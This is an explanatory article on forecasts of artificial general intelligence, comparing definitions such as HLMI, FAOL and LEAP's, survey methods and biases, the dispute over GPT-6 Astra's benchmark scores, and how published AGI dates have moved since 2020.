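# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence in the 2030s and of its integration into every sector of society

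## What counts as AGI, and what does a forecast date mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work, unlike a chess program or a translation system, which does one thing. As of late 2026, informed people expect it anywhere from 2027 to after 2050, and many favour the 2030s. A separate forecast concerns full integration, when AGI would be routinely used in production, products and services in every sector, with work reorganised around it.

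The term AGI began with a small group of researchers. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they rallied around it during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when hardly anyone in the field would talk about building thinking machines. Companies adopted it later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is too vague to test a forecast against, because it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Forecasters need a threshold they can check, and each group has written its own.

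### The main definitions

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which drew 2,778 responses, used high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as its main milestone, reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The remaining tasks include plumbing and surgery, so HLMI requires robots as well as software. These machines must cost less than human workers, but nobody has to have bought them yet.

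Other respondents to the same survey were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of FAOL only by 2116. On paper the two events are nearly the same, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording and what it led people to picture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts did not ask about deployment, but many respondents may have answered as if it had.

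HLMI also has a second, weaker meaning. Sarma and colleagues trace it to an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used the term for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore not be comparable.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the US public and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a system that is sold commercially. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The word "every" makes this demanding, because a system that outclassed nearly all lawyers,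 accountants and programmers but not nearly all literary translators would fail. The cost limit is looser. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, or $300 for work that would take a $60-an-hour professional one hour. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which is slightly different from forecasting when it will first exist.

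Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, needs criteria on which a referee can rule. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading
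- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

Metaculus has since retitled the question "weakly general AI", which is fairer. Some of the conditions now seem odd. A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, and a laboratory with a far more capable system might never test it on the Atari game. A credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria can also settle the question.

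A harder Metaculus question concerns the "first general AI system". The prediction market Manifold has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. One of the conditions is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. Sarma and colleagues say that some of the Metaculus criteria also include a robotics threshold, but the weakly general question has none.

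The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines most of its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR could exist inside one company for months without any customers using it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

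| Milestone | Physical work required? | Low cost required? | Commercial availability required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, every task | Yes, cheaper than people | No |
| FAOL | Yes, every occupation | Yes, cheaper than people | No |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | No | Up to five times the cost of human labor | Yes |
| Metaculus, weakly general | No | No | No, a public demonstration or statement is enough |
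| Metaculus, first general | Yes, a robotics test | No | No, a public announcement is enough |
| SAR | No | No fixed limit, but the company must prefer it to the human team | No |
| TED-AI | No | No fixed limit | No |

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and people began to argue over whether AGI had already arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers Astra to be AGI. His remarks at the press briefing, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), were less definite. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and is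 now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

Much of the case rested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "saturating" the test, with a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, reports both that score and a score of 62.7%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between steps. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets every model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on a harness that uses memory features OpenAI designed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s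 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with those features Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. A definition of AGI therefore also has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should solve the games on the standard harness.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, similarly objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the test measures fluid intelligence, which is only one part of intelligence. He expects people to find trivial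 things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. The researcher Gary Marcus complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had offered no definition. Astra meets one or two of the ten criteria on Marcus's own list.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had trained them to do. As Musser explains their view, generality is separate from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, would count only a system that learns better than people do from far less reading, and today's models do not meet that standard.

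Definitions written for business users tend to be easier to meet. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* divides AGI into four stages and counts Astra as the first, a "competent" system that works within one domain under close supervision. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he says excludes most actual jobs. In November 2026, after trying Claude Fable 5.2, a later model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, he judged it "almost" there, though still well behind people in some areas.

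AGI arrived by 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, and in 2026 under Forrester's. The experts' median forecast under LEAP's definition is 2050, though they answered in April and May 2026 and had not seen Astra. Very little of that spread comes from disagreement about what the model can do. Definitions do not explain all the differences between dates, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation, with the same data and definition, still reach very different dates.

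### How to read a forecast

A forecaster who gives a single year is usually summarising a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible year. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the 1,741 forecasters together gave a 25% chance by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, and they left 1.4% for dates after 2199. The later quartile is about twice as far from the median as the earlier one. This lopsidedness is normal, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be very late.

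An invented distribution shows what a median hides. Suppose a forecaster believes the following:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 7% | 7% |
| 2030–2039 | 30% | 37% |
| 2040–2049 | 22% | 59% |
| 2050–2059 | 13% | 72% |
| 2060–2099 | 16% | 88% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 12% | – |

If the chances are spread evenly within each decade, the running total passes 50% in 2045, so this person's median is 2045. They also give a 30% chance to the 2030s, more than to any other decade, and a 37% chance that AGI arrives before 2040. A newspaper could truthfully print "expert expects AGI in 2045" or "expert considers the 2030s the most likely decade for AGI". The most likely year, which statisticians call the mode, also falls in the 2030s, but any one year in that decade has only about a 3% chance. Some sites instead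 publish an "expected" year, which is a mean and can be pulled well past the median by a few very late possibilities.

Many published forecasts are conditional on an assumption. If the invented forecaster assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the 12% in the last row is removed and every other figure is divided by 0.88. The chance of AGI by the end of 2039 rises from 37% to 42%, and the median moves from 2045 to 2043.

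LEAP's 2050 is of this kind. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and then, supposing that it does, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. To remove the condition, multiply:

P(by 2039) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2039, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The same calculation gives 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median falls some years after 2050. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

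Other conditions are harder to remove. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much, Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. A reader who accepts 50% for TED-AI under that assumption but sees a 30% chance of such a slowdown would get 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, plus 0.3 times the chance of TED-AI before 2028 if development does slow.

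A forecast date also depends on how the survey combines its answers. AI Impacts asked each respondent for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. It fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which may differ from the year a typical respondent would name. Because a gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

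### Four dates

"The arrival of AGI" could mean any of four events. First, a system exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Second, it becomes affordable, costing no more to use than the work is worth. Third, firms and public bodies adopt it widely. Fourth, the economy reorganises around it, as firms redesign jobs, buildings, supply chains and rules to suit it. Integration is full only at this fourth stage. "Diffusion" usually means the whole spread of a technology through an economy, including reorganisation, while "adoption" means only the share of firms or people who use it at all.

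Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, with three stages that they call capability, deployment and societal transformation. They compare AI to the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that the gap must be as long for AI, because software spreads over existing networks, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. But signing up for a chatbot is a minimal form of adoption, so the ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about how fast a hospital or a steelworks can change.

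Every milestone in the table of definitions concerns the first or the second date. LEAP's goes furthest because it requires the system to be on sale, but a single paying customer would be enough to meet it. Computer scientists mostly forecast that a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

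## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters say about the 2030s?

Most of the survey evidence comes from AI Impacts' questionnaires to machine-learning researchers and from the LEAP panel. In the most recent AI Impacts round, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both surveys suggest that AGI will probably not arrive by the end of the 2030s, but the chance that it will is substantial, at roughly 45% based on the AI Impacts answers and 20% based on LEAP's.

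### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers four times. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Their pooled answers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. AI Impacts used the same two conferences in 2022, then widened the pool to six publication venues in 2023. That year it wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% of those it contacted took part.

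AI Impacts asked the questions for the fourth time in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Asked in | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
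|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2059 figure comes from Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later paper by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues on the 2023 round, implies 2060 for the 2022 survey.

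In the 2023 round, the estimated chance of HLMI rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or about two percentage points a year. If the 2024 forecast, which reaches 50% in 2042, rises at a similar pace, the chance is about 45% by the end of 2039. The 2023 respondents gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037, so their estimates suggest it is unlikely in the 2030s.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of researchers that a separate team ran in late 2019. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which makes it unlikely that AI Impacts' methods alone explain the dates around 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their pooled date had moved from 2062 to 2076, in the opposite direction from the later surveys, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant.

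### How individual answers become one date

AI Impacts collects the three points behind each respondent's curve in one of two ways, which it calls "fixed-probabilities" and "fixed-years". Under fixed probabilities, respondents say when the chance of HLMI will reach set levels such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Under fixed years, they give the chance that HLMI will exist by several set dates. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one form for the whole survey. Fixed-years respondents tend to give later dates, so the published figure falls between the results of the two forms.

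One reason may be that the fixed-probabilities form takes for granted that the chance will one day reach 90%. The fixed-years form lets a sceptic give low numbers throughout and leaves the rest to the fitted curve. Take an invented respondent who gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. A gamma curve that fits these answers almost exactly is

P(within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/179)

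This curve reaches 50% after about 124 years. The respondent was never asked about any date more than 40 years away, and might well have refused to guess about one. A published date in the next century can therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

Averaging the forecasts also affects the pooled date. Suppose five respondents give HLMI chances of 80%, 70%, 55%, 10% and 5% by 2040. Three of the five think it more likely than not by then, but the two sceptics pull the average down to 44%, so the pooled 50% year falls after 2040. The average takes account of how confident each person is, so this isn't a mistake, but "researchers expect HLMI in 2042" is a loose description of the result.

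Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went through both steps and concluded that each requires several judgement calls. He also combined the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, which AI Impacts had reported separately. Together they gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The combined answers therefore put the chance before 2040 below 20%, whereas the HLMI answers from 2023 alone imply roughly a third.

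### Tasks and occupations

Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it could come earlier if some of the hardest tasks belong to no occupation. Yet in all four survey rounds, respondents forecast FAOL at least 56 years after HLMI. AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. Even at the early end of the 2023 forecasts, HLMI reaches a 10% probability ten years before FAOL does.

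According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suspects that the definitions and the form of the questions both contribute. Some people also deny that the two questions are equivalent. Replying to criticism under the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a LEAP researcher called equating tasks with occupations "reasonably disputed". A job may involve more than the tasks in its description, such as deciding which of them to do next, but that is presumably also a task, and HLMI covers "every task".

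For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks AI could do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time and 60% within ten years. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be capable of 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. They thus expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. Forecast dates therefore depend heavily on whether respondents have the hardest few percent of tasks in mind. "Every occupation" may make them think of the one job that machines will never manage, while "every task" may suggest a long list of mostly easy things. This is conjecture, but it would explain how careful people can give contradictory answers to the two wordings.

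It is hard to say which date deserves more trust. Newspapers usually print the HLMI date. Grace admitted in 2022 that her 2059 estimate was biased because it left out the FAOL answers, which had been much later in 2016. Leaving them out makes the 2030s look more likely. Anyone who quotes 2042 for HLMI should also mention that researchers from the same sample, in the same month, implied 2098 for FAOL, which ought to come no later than HLMI.

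### LEAP's panel and its dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panelists repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts contacts a new list of authors for each survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, describes monthly surveys whose experts include computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers and people from industry. Wave 8, which included questions about AGI, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both that wave and the first, in summer 2025.

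Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by their 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives the overall chances:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' unconditional median is around 2057, because the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

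Multiplying medians this way can be inaccurate. In an invented panel of three, the forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes before 2100, at 25%, 60% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the forecasters' own estimates for AGI by 2039 work out to 12.5%, 48% and 9.5%, with a median of 12.5%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead, and calculating the error for LEAP would require the individual answers.

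AGI as LEAP defines it should come before HLMI, because it excludes physical work and has a looser cost limit. LEAP's experts also answered 16 months after AI Impacts' respondents, when AI had become much more capable. Yet their date is eight years later. This is probably partly because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. LEAP's requirement that a majority of the panel recognise AGI may also add some years. The choice of people and of question seems to have affected these two dates more than the difficulty of the milestone did.

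The experts were less cautious about the near future. Wave 8 also asked about a benchmark, run by the AI testing organisation METR, that measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. So the experts leave about twenty years between an AI that can usually do a programmer's full day of work and one that beats nearly every professional at nearly all non-physical work. Both forecasts may be right if the remaining work is much harder than programming. But the experts' benchmark forecasts already looked slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected models to complete tasks of 3.4 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's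 Mythos model.

There is also some doubt about which definition the panelists used for their forecasts. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives one definition, but a footnote refers instead to beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's standard is higher than the 90th percentile but covers fewer kinds of work.

### The dispute over LEAP's question form

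LEAP's first wave gave panelists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's forecast for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of that scenario.

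*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario should answer "30%" whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure. Likewise, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election. An expert might therefore think rapid progress almost impossible and still expect 23% of the panel to claim that it had happened.

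One of the report's researchers defended the design, arguing that the three scenarios are too loosely defined for any fact to settle which one came true, so the institute uses the panel's later judgement as the answer in order to reward panelists for accuracy. The researcher agreed, though, that the presentation needed work. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

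The correction did not address another complaint in the post. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected progress to stall had no scenario to choose, and the descriptions might lead everyone to treat quite fast progress as the minimum. The researcher replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither side could show how large the effect was, because measuring it would require asking at least two versions of the question.

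Wording can change answers greatly. The post cites a 2023 survey in which the same institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when the form asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed some rare events for comparison. LEAP's researcher reasonably attributed this to a special difficulty with very small probabilities, and the chance of AGI by 2039 is not very small.

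In Wave 8, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the vote-share objection does not apply to the AGI dates. They were still forecasting opinion, though, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. The quarrel over GPT-6 Astra suggests that such a delay is likely, so LEAP's dates may be somewhat later than when the panelists themselves expect AGI.

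### Who is missing from the samples

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to. Staff at these companies, who work with models before anyone outside has seen them, are therefore probably underrepresented. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges this.

Including more researchers from AI companies would probably bring the forecast dates forward. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth, but 25 interviews are too few to estimate how many years this difference would add to or take off a forecast. LEAP does include people from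 industry, yet its median expert still expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do.

Those company heads have an obvious interest in promising fast progress, but their recent record makes their forecasts harder to dismiss. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters even less.

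Selection can also work in the other direction, as Sarma and colleagues warn, because surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, every forecast showed a statistically significant difference depending on which conference respondents attended. Those at HLAI, a meeting devoted to human-level AI, gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. AI Impacts reduces this bias by writing to every author it can find at large general conferences.

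But most of those authors do not respond. A reader responding to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, because researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened it. The rate has since fallen to 10%. Grace addresses this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10%, so this rate is normal for a survey that large.

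Grace's defence is mostly about the extinction questions, but one of her findings affects the dates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier. On that basis, a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Grace still sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

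The age of the answers is a more serious problem than the response rate. The 2042 figure was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and LEAP's experts answered four months before Astra's release. Neither group of respondents could consider the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to forecast SAR in 2027.

Cybernews, a technology news site, polled researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after Astra's release. As the Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two-thirds therefore think AGI is here or expect it by 2031. This poll isn't comparable with the one that gave 2042, so the large difference between them doesn't show an equally large change in opinion. Cybernews polled only 103 people, so the 22.3% amounts to 23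 researchers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Contributing to a single unreviewed paper was enough to qualify. The poll also defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is a much lower standard than beating people at every task, and some researchers could reasonably think Astra had already met it.

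## How have published dates moved, and how accurate were earlier forecasts?

A survey records opinion in one month, and the next round often reaches different people. Forecasting websites and some individual forecasters revise their dates in public, which makes it easier to see how far a date has moved and why. In the first half of the 2020s, the best-documented dates moved from mid-century or later to around 2030. They moved one to four years later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. It is too early to tell whose AGI dates were right, but some smaller predictions have come due. On those, the boldest forecasters somewhat overestimated the pace of progress, while most experts underestimated it.

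### Metaculus

Since 2020, Metaculus users have been forecasting the date of the "first general AI system", the harder of the site's two AGI questions. Their median in 2020 was about 2070, according to an April 2026 review of forecasting methods by Sarma and colleagues.

| Reading | Median | Distance away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
| November 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
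| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

The median forecast date moved only three months later over the eleven months to July 2026. AI improved a great deal, but forecasters who had expected the improvement had no reason to change their dates. All of these figures predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on questions that have already closed, with events rated at 70% happening about 70% of the time. But those questions are mostly short-term and precisely worded. The site's checkable criteria also define AGI more narrowly, which usually makes it easier to achieve. Sarma and colleagues therefore suspect that the site's dates are earlier than they would be under a broader definition.

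### The AI Futures Project's revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies fully automate coding at the start of 2027 and build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the scenario, have a long record of dated forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects them, using "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

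In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the project interprets as a median of about 2070. By early 2020 his median was about 2050. That November he put the chance of reaching the "point of no return" by 2030 at 50%. His AGI median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since then.

Lifland's forecast moved more gradually, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 in December 2024. He made the 2022 revision after he and other forecasters "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of competition mathematics and academic knowledge.

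Since January 2026 both have also published medians for the Automated Coder, the project's coding milestone.

| Stated | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
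| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date after correcting errors in the project's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. That November, he moved it to 2035 based on a new version of the model. Kokotajlo had already moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February, partly because of an argument Lifland had helped to develop, and by November he thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026.

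Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reversed part of this shift in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had assumed that the time horizon, the length of software task that the best models can complete, doubled every 5.5 months. After seeing newer models, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Both moved their median AGI dates about a year and a half earlier.

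The changes in August were smaller. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated from time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters acknowledge in a footnote that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

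Less than three months later, METR estimated a speed-up in AI progress that even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given under a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

Their August medians for the Automated Coder also don't show how unsure some of them were. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was only 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, but he did not reach 90% until October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and reached 90% in January 2050.

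The question also changed slightly. Since August the three have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier written explanations implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that they had given this little thought and that some of them were assuming there would be none. A small part of the movement in the table may therefore come from this change rather than from new evidence.

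### How newspapers mistook a most likely year for a median

When the project published its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a long delay in its forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, opened by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old scenario's 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, but described the delay as about three years.

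These comparisons mixed different statistics. The forecasters' most likely year was 2027, but their medians were later. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 18% in 2028, and 47% after that or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. If this person later announces a median of 2030, the forecast has moved by two years, but a reporter who starts from 2027 will report a shift of three years.

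The new date was yet another statistic, the model's output with every input set to its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of the model's outputs. The inputs were Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later. Those are still substantial delays, so the newspapers were right about the direction.

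The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame because it had not made its old medians or its new most likely year prominent. The year in the scenario's title probably contributed too.

### Company leaders and their critics

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast more in the past year than anyone else discussed here. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he predicted "five to 10 years" in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years in October. The latest year in his forecast therefore moved from about 2035 to about 2029 in ten months. He has grown more confident partly because of progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

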